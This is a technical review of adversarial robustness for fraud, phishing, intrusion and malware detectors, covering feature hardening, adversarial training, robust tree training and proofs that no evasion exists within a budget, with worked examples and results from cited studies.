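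These results may understate how much removing features harms detection. Atif and Ali removed successive groups of features that might identify the test network, leaving 36, 32 and then 29. Scores on the original dataset barely changed, but only the 29-feature model worked well on another network. Benchmarks contain so many overlapping clues that a model can lose a useful feature without a visible drop in its score. The scoring rule also treats all ports as fixed, although an attacker can usually choose the port on their own machine.

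In other settings, removing the features attackers can change clearly hurts performance on unaltered traffic. *NetGuise* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies traffic from the first packets of a connection. Restricting it to the direction of each packet, which padding and delays don't affect, cut the evasion rate to 2.74%, but the classifier's F1 score on unaltered traffic was only 41.5%.

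Having fewer features doesn't in itself make a detector safer. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) trained neural networks on 12 to 123 features and gave the attacker an L-infinity budget, which allows changes to every feature. Evasion generally became easier as the number of features grew, as one would expect under such a budget, but several networks with 12 features were easier to evade than those with 30. The researchers chose the 12 for how well they predicted the label, regardless of how easily an attacker could change them.

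In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), removing features by a standard statistical criterion made a malware detector easier to evade. The paper's explanation is that a smaller model has to put more weight on each remaining feature, so changing one has a larger effect. For linear models, *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) discusses a measure of how evenly a model spreads its weights across features. The more even the weights, the more features an attacker should have to change.

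An operator can also keep a feature but limit how the model uses it. If attackers can easily send extra bytes but can't send fewer without weakening the attack, the operator can require that more bytes never lower the score, so that padding doesn't help them evade detection. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) describes an earlier malware detector by Incer and colleagues that works this way, but points out that attackers can often delete content easily too.

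### One cheap feature left in a phishing detector

Allagan and colleagues tested partial removal on 11,055 web pages, 4,898 of them phishing pages. Each of the 30 features can be suspicious, neutral or legitimate. They trained logistic regression, a random forest and two versions of gradient-boosted trees, including XGBoost, all with an area under the ROC curve between 0.979 and 0.995. Their published accuracies imply false-positive rates of about 2% to 5%, and stricter thresholds for flagging a page would reduce the budget an attacker needs to evade detection.

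Moving a feature one step, from suspicious to neutral or from neutral to legitimate, uses more of the attacker's budget the longer the change takes to have an effect. Changes to the page or its security certificate take hours or days and use 1 unit a step. Changes that take days or weeks, such as getting Google to index the site, use 3 units. Improving the domain's age, its traffic or its DNS records (which direct visitors to the site) takes weeks or months and uses 4 units. Allagan and colleagues cite a median campaign length of under 21 hours, so few phishers can wait that long. They also ran a strict version in which attackers could not make any feature in this slowest group fully legitimate.

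On 300 pages that all four models had caught, the median minimal evasion cost was 2 units for every model, although their accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%. In the reported survival figures, a budget of 2 units was enough to disguise 72% to 78% of pages, and 4 units was enough for at least 97%. The three features changed most often accounted for 82% to 96% of all edits at the standard costs. For one of the boosted models, these were the page's links, its certificate and where its forms send data.

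The next table shows what happened when they reduced the number of features.

| Features | Costs | Accuracy | Median minimal evasion cost | Pages with no disguise within 18 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Standard | 92.7–96.5% | 2 | 0% |
| All 30 | Strict | 92.7–96.5% | 2 | 0% |
| Certificate and 7 slower features | Standard | 86.9–90.4% | 2 | 0% |
| Certificate and 7 slower features | Strict | 86.9–90.4% | 2 | 17–19% (tree ensembles), 0% (logistic regression) |
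| 7 page features | Standard | 86.2–87.1% | 1 | 0% |

At standard costs, using the set with the certificate and seven slower features lowered accuracy by five to six percentage points and did not change the median. The certificate was the weak point because anyone can get one free within a day. It was the first feature changed in at least 97% of the cheapest disguises.

Under the strict costs, the tree ensembles became harder to evade with some pages, mainly those that already had a valid certificate and so couldn't improve it. But attackers could still get more than half of all flagged pages past detection for 2 units or less. Logistic regression had no similar group of harder pages. It adds up the effects of separate changes, so the partial improvements that the strict costs still allowed were probably enough to evade it.

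Allagan and colleagues evaluated six feature sets, and each allowed some change that cost 2 units or less. Removing the certificate from the eight-feature set would raise the minimum cost to at least 3 units. They don't report how accurate the model would be without it, which an operator would need to know. Their benchmark dates from 2015 and lacks newer signals such as a page's visual similarity to the site it imitates.

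### What the cost-floor proposition proves

Allagan and colleagues use a short proposition to explain why the four models performed alike. Let c_min be the lowest cost of any single change. If a share α of the flagged pages can evade a given model through one change at that cost, then

Pr(MEC(x) ≤ c_min) ≥ α

and if α is at least one half, the median can't be higher than c_min.

If a page can evade the model through one change costing c_min, its minimal evasion cost is at most c_min. Such pages make up at least a share α of those flagged, which proves the inequality. If that share is at least half, the median minimal evasion cost among flagged pages is also at most c_min.

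In the experiments, c_min was 1 unit. At standard costs, the measured α was 0.31 for the full feature set, 0.28 for the set with the certificate and 0.62 for the page features. Only the last exceeds one half, so the proposition explains the median only for the page features. For the full set, it guarantees that 31% of pages can evade detection for 1 unit, but the median of 2 units was measured and does not follow from the proposition.

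Allagan and colleagues also conclude that changing the type of model can't overcome this limit while the features and costs stay the same. That holds only for models with a large α, and α depends on the model. A logistic regression could receive all 30 features and give zero weight to those that are cheap to change. Its α would then be 0, because no page could evade it through a cheap change. The four models were probably alike because all were trained for accuracy on the same data, in which the cheap features are good predictors.

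A limit on every possible model needs a stronger condition, which is that attackers can make malicious inputs look the same as legitimate ones. Suppose 100 legitimate payments and 10 frauds differ only in their email domain. Once the thieves switch domains, all 110 rows are identical, so any model must flag all of them or none. *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017) separates this problem from errors that a better model could avoid:

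E_a(f\*) − E(f\*) = [E_a(f′) − E(f\*)] + [E_a(f\*) − E_a(f′)]

Here E is the error rate without an attack and E_a is the error rate under attack. The best model for unaltered inputs is f\*, and the best for altered inputs is f′. The first bracket is the feature vulnerability, which remains even with the best possible model. The second is the learning vulnerability, which retraining can reduce.

Retraining on altered examples helped only a little in tests on malicious Flash files. The attack could add up to 100 elements to each file. Against a retrained model, it produced files that looked more like harmless ones, and an approximate measure of feature vulnerability rose from 0.076 to 0.131. The researchers concluded that the detector needed different features. Allagan and colleagues didn't measure whether their altered pages matched legitimate ones, so a different model might still tell the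 two apart.

### Making changes more expensive

Hardening a feature means making it more expensive to change while keeping it in the model. The invented payment shows why this can work better than removing the feature. That payment gets through if the attacker changes any two of the email domain ($1), device ($20) and card type ($30).

| What the bank does | Cheapest successful change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
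| Nothing | Email and device | $21 |
| Fixes the card type | Email and device | $21 |
| Fixes the device | Email and card | $31 |
| Fixes the email | Device and card | $50 |
| Fixes the email and device | None | Infinite |
| Removes the email from the score | Device | $20 |

Preventing attackers from changing the email field raises their cost from $21 to $50, but removing the field from the model lowers it to $20. Without the 0.30 that the email adds, the payment's score starts at 0.65, and a new device alone is enough to get it through. Retraining the model or choosing a stricter threshold could make up for this. Preventing changes to the card type doesn't raise the cost, because the cheapest disguise leaves the card type alone.

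The bank gains nothing by making a convincing new email cost the thief more than $30, so it doesn't have to make the change impossible. If the email cost p dollars instead of $1, the cheapest disguise would cost p + 20 dollars until p reached 30. Beyond that, the thief would change the device and card for $50 instead.

Hardening often means replacing a field that the customer supplies with one that the bank can check. Instead of the email address entered with a payment, a bank could use an address that the customer verified months earlier. It could also store a secret key on the customer's phone and check it at each payment, because a key is harder to fake than a device type. Another option is to use the bank's own records of how long the customer has used the device. Someone who has just stolen a card can't create a year of history, though they might take over an account that already has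 that history.

After a feature is hardened, an attacker needs only enough money and effort for the easiest way around the check. For example, if a thief can persuade the bank's call centre to register another phone, the strength of the key makes little difference.

For the IEEE-CIS payments, it would help most to harden the email domain and device type, the cheapest fields to change at Kireev and colleagues' prices. If a bank kept thieves from changing either field, they would need at least a new $20 card, and some would be unable to evade the detector. Hardening only one field would stop fewer thieves, because some payments may need only a change to the other.

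Allagan and colleagues recalculated the cost of evading their phishing detectors, assuming that some changes cost attackers more. Doubling the cost of every change in the lowest-cost group raised the median cost of evasion for one of the boosted models from 2 units to 4, and quadrupling it raised the median to 8. Moving only the certificate into the middle group raised the median to 3 for the set of eight features. With all 30 features, the median stayed at 2 because attackers could change other page features instead. Doubling the cost of the slowest changes also had no effect. These calculations show which increases would make evasion more costly, but not whether anyone could impose them in practice.

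Raising the price of changing a feature also deters only attackers who would gain less than that price. In the HomeCredit experiments, Kireev and colleagues priced a new SIM card at $10, a temporary change to official documents at $100 and a forged diploma at $1,000. The average profit from a successful application was $400,000 to $600,000, so making any of these ten times as expensive would hardly matter. The lender would need to verify the information at its source, for instance by confirming the applicant's income with the employer. For fields with nothing to verify, such as the hour of the application, it makes more sense to remove them.

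A feature that attackers can't change protects the bank only if the model gives it enough weight. The neural network in the FRAUD-RLA tests seems to have given too little weight to the customer's and terminal's histories.

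## Does training on simulated attacks make a detector robust?

A bank that cannot verify a field but needs to keep it can use adversarial training to try to make its model depend on that field less. A program alters known frauds to disguise them, staying within the attacker's assumed budget, and adds the altered versions to the training data, still labelled as fraud.

### A contest inside the training loop

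Ordinary training looks for the model weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done their worst. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, write this as a min-max problem:

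min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the training examples, δ is a change to the input x, S is the set of changes the budget allows, and L is the loss when the true label is y. The inner maximization finds the attacker's best disguise against the current model, and the outer minimization adjusts the model to reduce the loss those disguises cause. The program alternates between the two because a disguise that fools the model now may not fool it after the next update.

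In the invented payment from earlier, the card type, email domain and device add 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25 to the score. Training on the $21 disguise, which uses a new email and device, might shift those weights to 0.55, 0.10 and 0.30. The disguised payment would then score 0.55 and be flagged, and the cheapest way past the detector would be a new card, at $30. But an honest customer with the same type of card, who scored 0.40 and raised no alarm before training, would now also score 0.55 and be flagged.

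Adversarial retraining is a variant that takes less computing. Developers attack the finished model once, add the disguised examples to the training data and train again. The new model then learns only from disguises that worked on the old one. Full adversarial training avoids this but takes 8 to 10 times as much computing as ordinary training of a neural network, according to earlier work that Dyrmishi and colleagues cite.

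### Why the inner search is hard on tables

That estimate assumes a fast attack such as PGD, which needs only a few gradient steps per example. On tabular data, those steps can produce an impossible payment, such as one made with a device that is 70% Android and 30% iPhone. Searches that assign each payment a single valid category, such as the greedy search of Kireev and colleagues, avoid this problem but need thousands of model evaluations to disguise one payment. That takes seconds, which is acceptable in a test but too slow for a training loop that needs many thousands of disguised payments.

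Dyrmishi and colleagues timed PGD against more realistic attacks. For botnet traffic, PGD took 0.12 seconds per example, while FENCE, an attack that respects the rules linking traffic features, took 0.95. For malware, PGD took 0.002 seconds per example, while an attack that modifies real program files took 45.3. At those speeds, disguising 100,000 malware examples once would take about three minutes with PGD and 52 days with the realistic attack, and adversarial training repeats this step as the model changes.

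### A convenient attacker who is slightly too strong

Kireev and colleagues avoided this problem with a three-part method that trains the detector against an attacker who is at least as powerful as the real one but easier to simulate.

The method first one-hot encodes the categorical features. During training, it lets the simulated attacker use points between the valid categories, so that projected gradient descent (PGD) can search a continuous space.

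Next they replace the true cost with a lower bound that also covers those in-between points. For a categorical field, the bound is

m · ½ ‖x̄ − x̄′‖₁

where x̄ and x̄′ are the encoded values before and after the change, ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes in all columns, and m is the price of the cheapest switch available. Suppose a thief with a Visa card would pay $20 for a Mastercard and $35 for an American Express card. Either switch changes two columns by 1 each, so the bound charges $20 for both, and a card that is half Visa and half Mastercard costs $10. Numeric fields have a price per unit, which can be different for increases and decreases.

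Because the bound never exceeds the true cost, the simulated attacker can use every disguise that a real attacker could afford. It can also use some that are too expensive or impossible in reality. Overestimating the attacker is the safer error, but the model may lose accuracy by learning to resist attacks that nobody could make.

The last part keeps the simulated attacker within budget. After each gradient step, the program moves the proposed changes to the nearest point whose total price is no more than ε. The allowed region is a weighted L1 ball, meaning all sets of changes δ for which Σ wᵢ|δᵢ| ≤ ε, where wᵢ is the price per unit. The nearest affordable point has a simple form:

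δ*ᵢ = sign(δᵢ) · max(|δᵢ| − λwᵢ, 0)

with λ just large enough to bring the total down to ε. If one feature costs $1 per unit and another costs $3, raising the first by 4 units and the second by 2 would cost $10. With a $5 budget, λ is 0.5, so the changes shrink to 3.5 and 0.5 units, which cost $3.50 and $1.50. The expensive change shrinks most.

To train against profit-seeking attackers, the program gives each input x its own budget, g(x) − τ, and leaves the input unaltered if that budget is negative.

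All this requires a gradient, so the method suits neural networks and logistic regression. Tree ensembles need training methods of their own.

### What happens when the bank guesses wrong

Kireev and colleagues trained with this relaxed form of PGD but tested with their greedy search, which makes only whole changes at the true prices. This is a harder test than repeating the training attack, although both attacks use the same list of prices.

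| Model trained against | Attacker in the test | Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | Home loans (HomeCredit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Fixed budget | Profits only by spending more than the bank assumed | Same |
| Minimum profit | Minimum profit | Succeeds only by accepting less profit than the bank assumed | Does worse than with no defence, but some attacks succeed even at higher profits than assumed |
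| Minimum profit | Fixed budget | Does worse than with no defence | Does worse, by a larger margin |
| Fixed budget | Minimum profit | Does worse as the assumed budget rises | Does about as well, and in one case better |

The result in the first row depends on a good estimate of the attacker's budget. A model trained against attackers with $10 gave little protection against attackers who spent $1,000, and those attackers made high profits. This difference in budgets matters mainly for the loans, because changing all three mutable fields of a payment costs about $20 at the paper's prices.

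In the last row, training against a fixed budget of $4,000 raised the profit of HomeCredit attackers who weighed cost against gain. Kireev and colleagues don't explain this, but their prices suggest a reason. Raising a stated income by a dollar costs the attacker a dollar, so an attacker with a $4,000 budget can't add $50,000 of income. Training against that budget may therefore have made the model rely more on income, which helps an attacker who is seeking a $500,000 loan and can reasonably spend $50,000 to get it.

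Training against profit-seeking attackers avoids this mistake because the attacker's budget grows with the size of the loan. At the same accuracy, it protected better against these attackers than fixed-budget training did. Neither method was consistently better against attackers with a fixed budget, so a bank that doesn't know what its attackers want should assume they want a profit.

The loss in clean performance varied widely. On HomeCredit, training with a minimum profit of $1 million cut the attack success rate by 40% without reducing accuracy, even though the program then alters only loans of more than $1 million. On the payments, training against a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that dropping the three mutable fields would have been better, as the previous section explained.

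### Carrying a change through to the aggregates

Kireev and colleagues avoided fields that depend on one another, but a bank's model relies on aggregates that change whenever a thief alters a payment. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023), Melo, Bravo and colleagues at Feedzai, a fraud-detection software company, included these changes in the training loop.

The simulated fraudster changes the raw fields of one payment, and the program works out the effect on about 250 engineered features, a process called attack propagation. The fraudster never edits an aggregate directly. Raising a card's payment count for the past 24 hours from 5 to 12, for example, would mean finding seven other payments to move into that period, and moving them would change other totals.

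Some updates can be calculated exactly. If a card has spent 1,200 in the past hour, including the current payment of 100, cutting that payment to 50 makes the total 1,150. Delays are harder, because a payment made three hours later has a different set of payments in the hour before it. For large groups, such as all purchases from a big online shop in a month, the program uses the average value of the aggregate at the new time, since one payment hardly affects it. For small groups, such as one card's recent purchases, a separate model estimates how the aggregate would change. Melo and colleagues removed the aggregates that these models estimated badly, which made no significant difference to the detector's ordinary performance.

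They set the attacker's costs after interviewing fraud experts, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of payment | Up to 18 |
| Amount | Up to 26 |
| New card number with otherwise identical details | 33 |
| Entirely new card | 49 |

An attacker with a budget of 30 therefore can't change cards. Melo and colleagues call these values illustrative, and the costs are only relative, so a bank can't compare them with what a fraudster would gain.

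The data were about 34 million online card payments from a payment processor, 1.2% of them fraudulent. The detector was a gradient-boosted tree ensemble. In each round of training, a search disguised 5% of the training frauds, and the ensemble then added trees to correct its mistakes. The search used the model's scores, so it needed no gradient.

Melo and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve up to a false-positive rate of 1%, rescaled so that a perfect detector scores 1. The ordinary detector scored 0.42 and caught 58% of frauds at a 1% false-positive rate. Moderate attacks cut its score by about 30%, and the most aggressive attacks reduced it to the level of guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage but lowered the score on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%, to about 0.39–0.40.

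The test used the same kind of search as the training, but ran it again against each trained model, on payments from later weeks and with several budgets. A larger training budget didn't always help. The model trained with a budget of 30 resisted small attacks better than models trained with larger budgets, and training budgets of 65 and 82 gave similar results because both allow a new card. The most important factor is whether the training includes the kinds of change the fraudster will make.

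The loss on clean data may also be larger than it looks during development. For one of the milder settings, the loss was only about 1% on validation data from the four weeks before the test period.

### FraudBench's comparison of defences

FraudBench, the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, compares adversarial training with two other defenses. One clips any numeric value more than three standard deviations from the mean. The other replaces the neural network with an ensemble that averages the predictions of logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network. The attacker had to respect the domain rules and the mask on every dataset except the credit-card data, which have no rules.

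| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

The figures are PR-AUC, and every column except the first gives the score under attack. Adversarial training was the best option for the neural network on all three datasets with rules. The largest gain was on Lending Club, where the undefended model's score had fallen below that of random guessing. On the credit-card data, the scores varied so much between runs that the small loss means little.

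Clipping didn't help, which isn't surprising because the attack moves each numeric value by at most a tenth of a standard deviation and most altered values stay well inside the clipping limits. Clipping can also remove useful information from genuine outliers, which may be why the scores on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov fell.

The ensemble is a different model, so we can't tell from its column what averaging would add to the neural network's defence. Its score of 0.030 on IEEE-CIS is slightly worse than guessing, which would score about 0.035. A bank that chose the ensemble for its 0.794 on the credit-card data would be relying on results from about ten frauds in each test set.

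These tests used the same attack (CAPGD) and budget as the training, so they measure the defence under favourable conditions. Zeng and colleagues give scores without an attack only for the undefended model, so the training's effect on those scores is unknown. On two datasets, the defended model scored higher under attack than the undefended model did without one. The extra training examples may have made it a better model in general, or it may have learned to recognise the attack.

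### When a disguise makes fraud easier to spot

A larger experiment on Lending Club data shows how a model can learn to recognise an attack. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) used 396,030 loans and let applicants change details such as income, debt ratio and credit-card balance. They trained each model on 80% ordinary and 20% altered applications, then tested it on every attack, including those it hadn't been trained on.

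The attacks included FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the model's decision boundary, and salt-and-pepper noise, which randomly sets some values to their minimum or maximum. The table shows the share of defaults that a transformer detected.

| Training | False-positive rate | Unaltered | FGSM | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.0% | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |
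| FGSM | 11.4% | 68.4% | 94.4% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| PGD | 15.1% | 73.9% | 94.3% | 72.9% | 71.6% |
| DeepFool | 13.7% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| Noise | 13.9% | 72.5% | 62.5% | 46.7% | 70.3% |
| All four | 15.7% | 75.0% | 95.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% |

The noise also alters good loans, so false-positive rates in that column are two to three percentage points higher than shown.

After FGSM training, the transformer caught 94.4% of altered defaults but only 68.4% of unaltered ones, so altering an application made a risky applicant more likely to be caught. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM and PGD shift the mutable fields by a fixed amount, and that the model learned to treat this shift as a sign of default.

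The results for logistic regression suggest the test was also easier than it appears. The model's score is a weighted sum, so an FGSM change computed on the model itself can only make a default look safer. Yet after FGSM training, the model caught more altered defaults (86.8%) than unaltered ones (71.0%). The researchers must therefore have computed the changes on another model, probably the undefended one. An applicant who could plan against the trained model wouldn't leave the same pattern of changes.

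They regard the smaller gains from DeepFool training as real hardening, because DeepFool makes no fixed shift. That is less certain if they also computed DeepFool's changes against the undefended model, since a change that barely gets past one model may fail on any model with a slightly different boundary.

The transformer trained on all four attacks had the best balance. It detected almost as many unaltered defaults as the ordinarily trained version, at about the same false-positive rate, and was the only version to detect more than 72% of defaults under every attack. The results followed the same pattern on data from Prosper, another lending platform. But training on FGSM or PGD alone didn't help against noise, and training on noise made the transformer slightly weaker against the other attacks.

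Higher accuracy on unaltered loans can hide a drop in detection. Niewzwaag and colleagues note that FGSM training raised the transformer's accuracy on these loans from 82.4% to 84.6%. Its detection rate fell from 75.9% to 68.4%. Accuracy rose because the model flagged fewer good loans, which are far more common than defaults. The area under the ROC curve hardly changed, at 0.901 against 0.905, so most of the lost detection comes from a shift in the scores, and a lower threshold could recover it.

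*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* gives another example of a model that scored better under attack without becoming more resistant. PGD training raised a credit model's ROC area from 0.658 to 0.666 under the same PGD attack, and from 0.735 to 0.743 without an attack. The attack therefore lowered the area by about 0.077 both before and after training.

### Intrusion detectors

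Network operators face the same choice between a fast attack that produces impossible flows and a slow one that doesn't. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether a model trained on the fast kind can resist the slow kind. For botnet traffic, training on examples from PGD, the fast attack, protected the detector against FENCE, the slow one. For malware, training on unrealistic examples gave little or no protection against attacks that modify real files, and adding more of these examples didn't help.

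They explain the difference by two properties of the altered examples. One is direction, meaning whether the fast attack changes the features in the same way as the realistic attack. The other is what they call aggressiveness:

aggressiveness = D(x, x′) / D(x, xⁿⁿ)

where D is the distance between two examples, x′ is the altered version of x, and xⁿⁿ is the nearest genuine example that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants. On the botnet data, the two attacks moved flows in similar directions and by similar amounts. On the malware data, the unrealistic attacks went in other directions and made much smaller changes. An operator can check both properties on a small sample of realistic attacks before deciding whether fast examples are good enough for training.

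*Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) combines adversarial training with an ensemble. It reports that the ensemble detected 87.55% of altered attacks on NSL-KDD and 91.24% on UNSW-NB15. These attacks came from a generative adversarial network, in which one network creates examples and another tries to tell them from real ones. The ensemble also detected 100% of the attacks altered with FGSM on NSL-KDD. The paper compares the ensemble with classifiers that had only ordinary training, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from adversarial training and how much from using an ensemble. If the ensemble trained on examples from the same two attack methods, the scores may also partly reflect recognition of familiar attacks, as they did for the loans.

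*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tests eight attacks on fifteen models, then proposes a system for recognizing evasion attempts. An adversarially trained ensemble sorts traffic into normal, attack and adversarial, and a second model identifies which method altered the adversarial traffic. This could help investigators by alerting them that someone is trying to evade the detector. The approach depends on the attacker using a method that leaves familiar traces.

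Operators should also measure how much a detector could gain from this training before adopting it. The undefended tree ensembles that Zaro tested missed only 0.3% of altered flows at budgets up to 0.2, which leaves adversarial training almost nothing to improve. Training on disguised copies of known attacks is also unlikely to help those models detect the unseen attack families they missed.

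## Can tree-based detectors be made robust, and can this be proved?

Adversarial training can make a tree ensemble more robust by adding disguised frauds to its training data. Training can also account for the attacker when selecting each test in a tree, to avoid tests that a small change can defeat. Neither approach proves that the finished detector is robust. But trees consist of simple comparisons, so a solver can sometimes prove that no evasion within a given budget will succeed.

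### Choosing a split with the attacker in mind

An ordinary training program builds a tree from the top down. At each node, it tries every feature and every threshold between neighbouring values, keeps the split that best separates the two classes, and repeats this on each side. It does not account for how close the inputs lie to the threshold, so a small change may be enough to move a fraudulent input to the other side.

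Suppose a bank detects fraud using one feature, the number of minutes since the card's previous payment. Its past data contains four frauds, with values of 1, 3, 6 and 8, and four legitimate payments, with values of 12, 15, 20 and 30. A threshold of 10 separates the two groups. But if thieves can wait up to five minutes longer, they can raise the values of 6 and 8 to 11 and 13, and the threshold will classify both frauds as legitimate.

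Robust splitting counts every input that the attacker can move across the threshold on whichever side does the most harm.

| Threshold | False alarms | Frauds missed, no attack | Frauds missed if thieves wait | Total errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 13.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 17.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Ordinary training sets the threshold at 10 minutes, while robust training sets it at 13.5, which no thief can reach. But the robust tree also flags an honest customer who paid again after 12 minutes.

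The worst case is easy to find here because only frauds move. If inputs of both classes can cross the split, the worst side for one may depend on where the others go, and 20 such inputs allow more than a million arrangements. Robust Trees, a 2019 method, tries only four. Chen and colleagues place the inputs one at a time, each on the side that makes the split worse. On four benchmark datasets, this found a more harmful arrangement than Robust Trees did in 88% to nearly 100% of the splits they evaluated. Their method can still miss the worst arrangement.

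### Different limits for raising and lowering a feature

Training uses Chen and colleagues' separate limits for each feature at this step. If an attacker can raise a feature by up to h and lower it by up to l, the inputs that can cross a threshold η are those between η − h and η + l. In the example, h is five minutes and l is zero, so frauds between 5 and 10 can cross a threshold of 10. A feature that is easy to change has wide limits, so more inputs can cross its thresholds and training is less likely to choose splits on it.

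In the Twitter case study, they used 422,672 links and 25 features, and turned their cost ratings (negligible, low, medium or high) into limits. For example, they rated shortening the geographic distance covered by a chain of redirects as very costly, because spammers who rely on compromised machines can't choose where those machines are.

The table compares some of the resulting boosted-tree detectors. The four percentages for the cost-aware models are the limits for features of negligible, low, medium and high cost, as shares of a feature's range. Attack cost is the average minimum cost of evasion, on a scale where moving a negligible-cost feature across its whole range costs 1.

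| Training | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| Uniform limit of 3% | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| Uniform limit of 5% | 94.5% | 7.3% | 0.133 |
| Uniform limit of 10% | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |
| Cost-aware, 12/6/3/0% | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| Cost-aware, 9/6/3/3% | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 |
| Cost-aware, 32/16/8/0% | 93.9% | 9.6% | 0.034 |

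The best cost-aware model raised the attack cost 10.6 times over ordinary training. This large gain started from a very low base, so an attacker could still evade the average detection by changing one low-cost feature by about a tenth of its range.

Uniform limits can make evasion even more expensive, but only with false-positive rates that few operators would accept. The uniform 3% limit is a fairer comparison for the cost-aware 9/6/3/3% model, which had half the false-positive rate and cost 13% to 30% more to evade under each of the four price lists that Chen and colleagues used. Some of this gain may come from their better way of placing inputs, because they trained the uniform models with Robust Trees. With uniform limits on other data, their method increased the distance needed to evade boosted trees by an average of 25% over Robust Trees.

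The detectors also weren't compared at the same false-positive rate. The ordinary model would probably be harder to evade if its threshold were low enough to raise as many false alarms as the others. Simply widening the limits can make a detector worse. In the last row, it more than doubled the false-positive rate of the 12/6/3/0% model and cut its attack cost by two-thirds.

### TREANT: attacks as a list of priced rules

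*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) describes the attacker by a list of rewriting rules. Each rule names a feature, the values to which the rule applies, the change it allows and how much of the attacker's budget it uses. The attacker can apply rules in any order, and repeat them, until the budget runs out.

For data on 30,000 credit-card customers, one rule lets an attacker raise a credit limit that is below 200,000 New Taiwan dollars by up to 20,000. Each use takes 10 units of the attacker's budget. With 40 units, an attacker could raise a limit of 150,000 to 170,000, then 190,000, then 210,000. The rule then no longer applies, and the attacker has 10 units left for another rule, such as one that shortens a recorded payment delay by a month.

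For each possible split, TREANT sorts the training records into those that always go left, those that always go right, and those whose side depends on the attacker. It then chooses the predictions for both sides that minimise the loss, counting each uncertain record at the larger of its two possible losses. For common loss functions, a standard numerical method can find these predictions without listing every way the uncertain records could be divided between the two sides.

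A split that is safe when first chosen can become unsafe as the tree grows. In a worked example with seven records, the attacker did the most damage by pushing one record to the right side of the split, for a total loss of 3.70. Splitting the right side again improved the prediction for that record, so the attacker could do more damage by leaving it on the left, and the loss rose to 3.75. TREANT therefore restricts later predictions so that the attacker gains nothing by switching moves. With that restriction, the second split lowered the loss to 3.00.

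The next table shows the area under the ROC curve on the credit data when attackers had the budget assumed in training. Adversarial boosting is a form of adversarial training that adds altered examples before each new tree.

| Budget | Adversarial boosting | Robust Trees | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.749 | 0.748 | 0.765 |
| 30 | 0.661 | 0.655 | 0.745 |
| 60 | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

TREANT's score hardly fell as the attacker's budget grew. Robust Trees did slightly worse than adversarial boosting. Calzavara and colleagues attribute this to the four-case shortcut in Robust Trees, and to the fact that the method does not account for how the attacker will respond as the tree grows. The test lets the attacker alter every record, including those of customers who will repay, so it probably overstates the harm to a lender. The results also don't include a detection rate at a fixed false-positive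 rate.

Chen and colleagues object that working through combinations of rules during training takes a lot of computation, whereas their limits show immediately which inputs can cross a threshold. They didn't test the two methods against each other.

### Proving that no evasion exists

Proving that an input can't evade a trained ensemble requires ruling out every change within the budget. There are infinitely many possible values, but the ensemble's output can change only when a value crosses one of its thresholds. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) use this in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* to write evasion as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

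A hypothetical detector has three trees with one test each. It adds up the trees' points and flags a payment if the total is above 0.

| Test | Variable | Points if yes | Points if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 minutes since the last payment | p | 1 | −1 |
| Less than 20 minutes since the last payment | r | 2 | −3 |
| Amount above $200 | q | 1 | −1 |

Each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A thief plans to spend $250 four minutes after the card's last payment, which scores 4. Each minute of waiting costs the thief $2, because the owner may cancel the card, and each dollar taken off the amount costs $1. Waiting until minute 10 therefore costs $12, waiting until minute 20 costs another $20, and lowering the amount to $200 costs $50. The cheapest evasion is the solution to

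minimise 12(1 − p) + 20(1 − r) + 50(1 − q)

subject to 2p + 5r + 2q ≤ 5 and p ≤ r

The first condition requires a total score of 0 or less. The second keeps the answers consistent, since any wait under 10 minutes is also under 20. Without it, the solver would return a $20 evasion with p = 1 and r = 0, which is impossible because the payment would have to be made both before minute 10 and after minute 20. The true minimum cost of evasion is $32, for waiting until minute 20. If the bank adds a budget of $30 as a further condition, the program has no solution, so the payment has a certificate for $30. It has no certificate for $40, because the $32 evasion fits within that budget.

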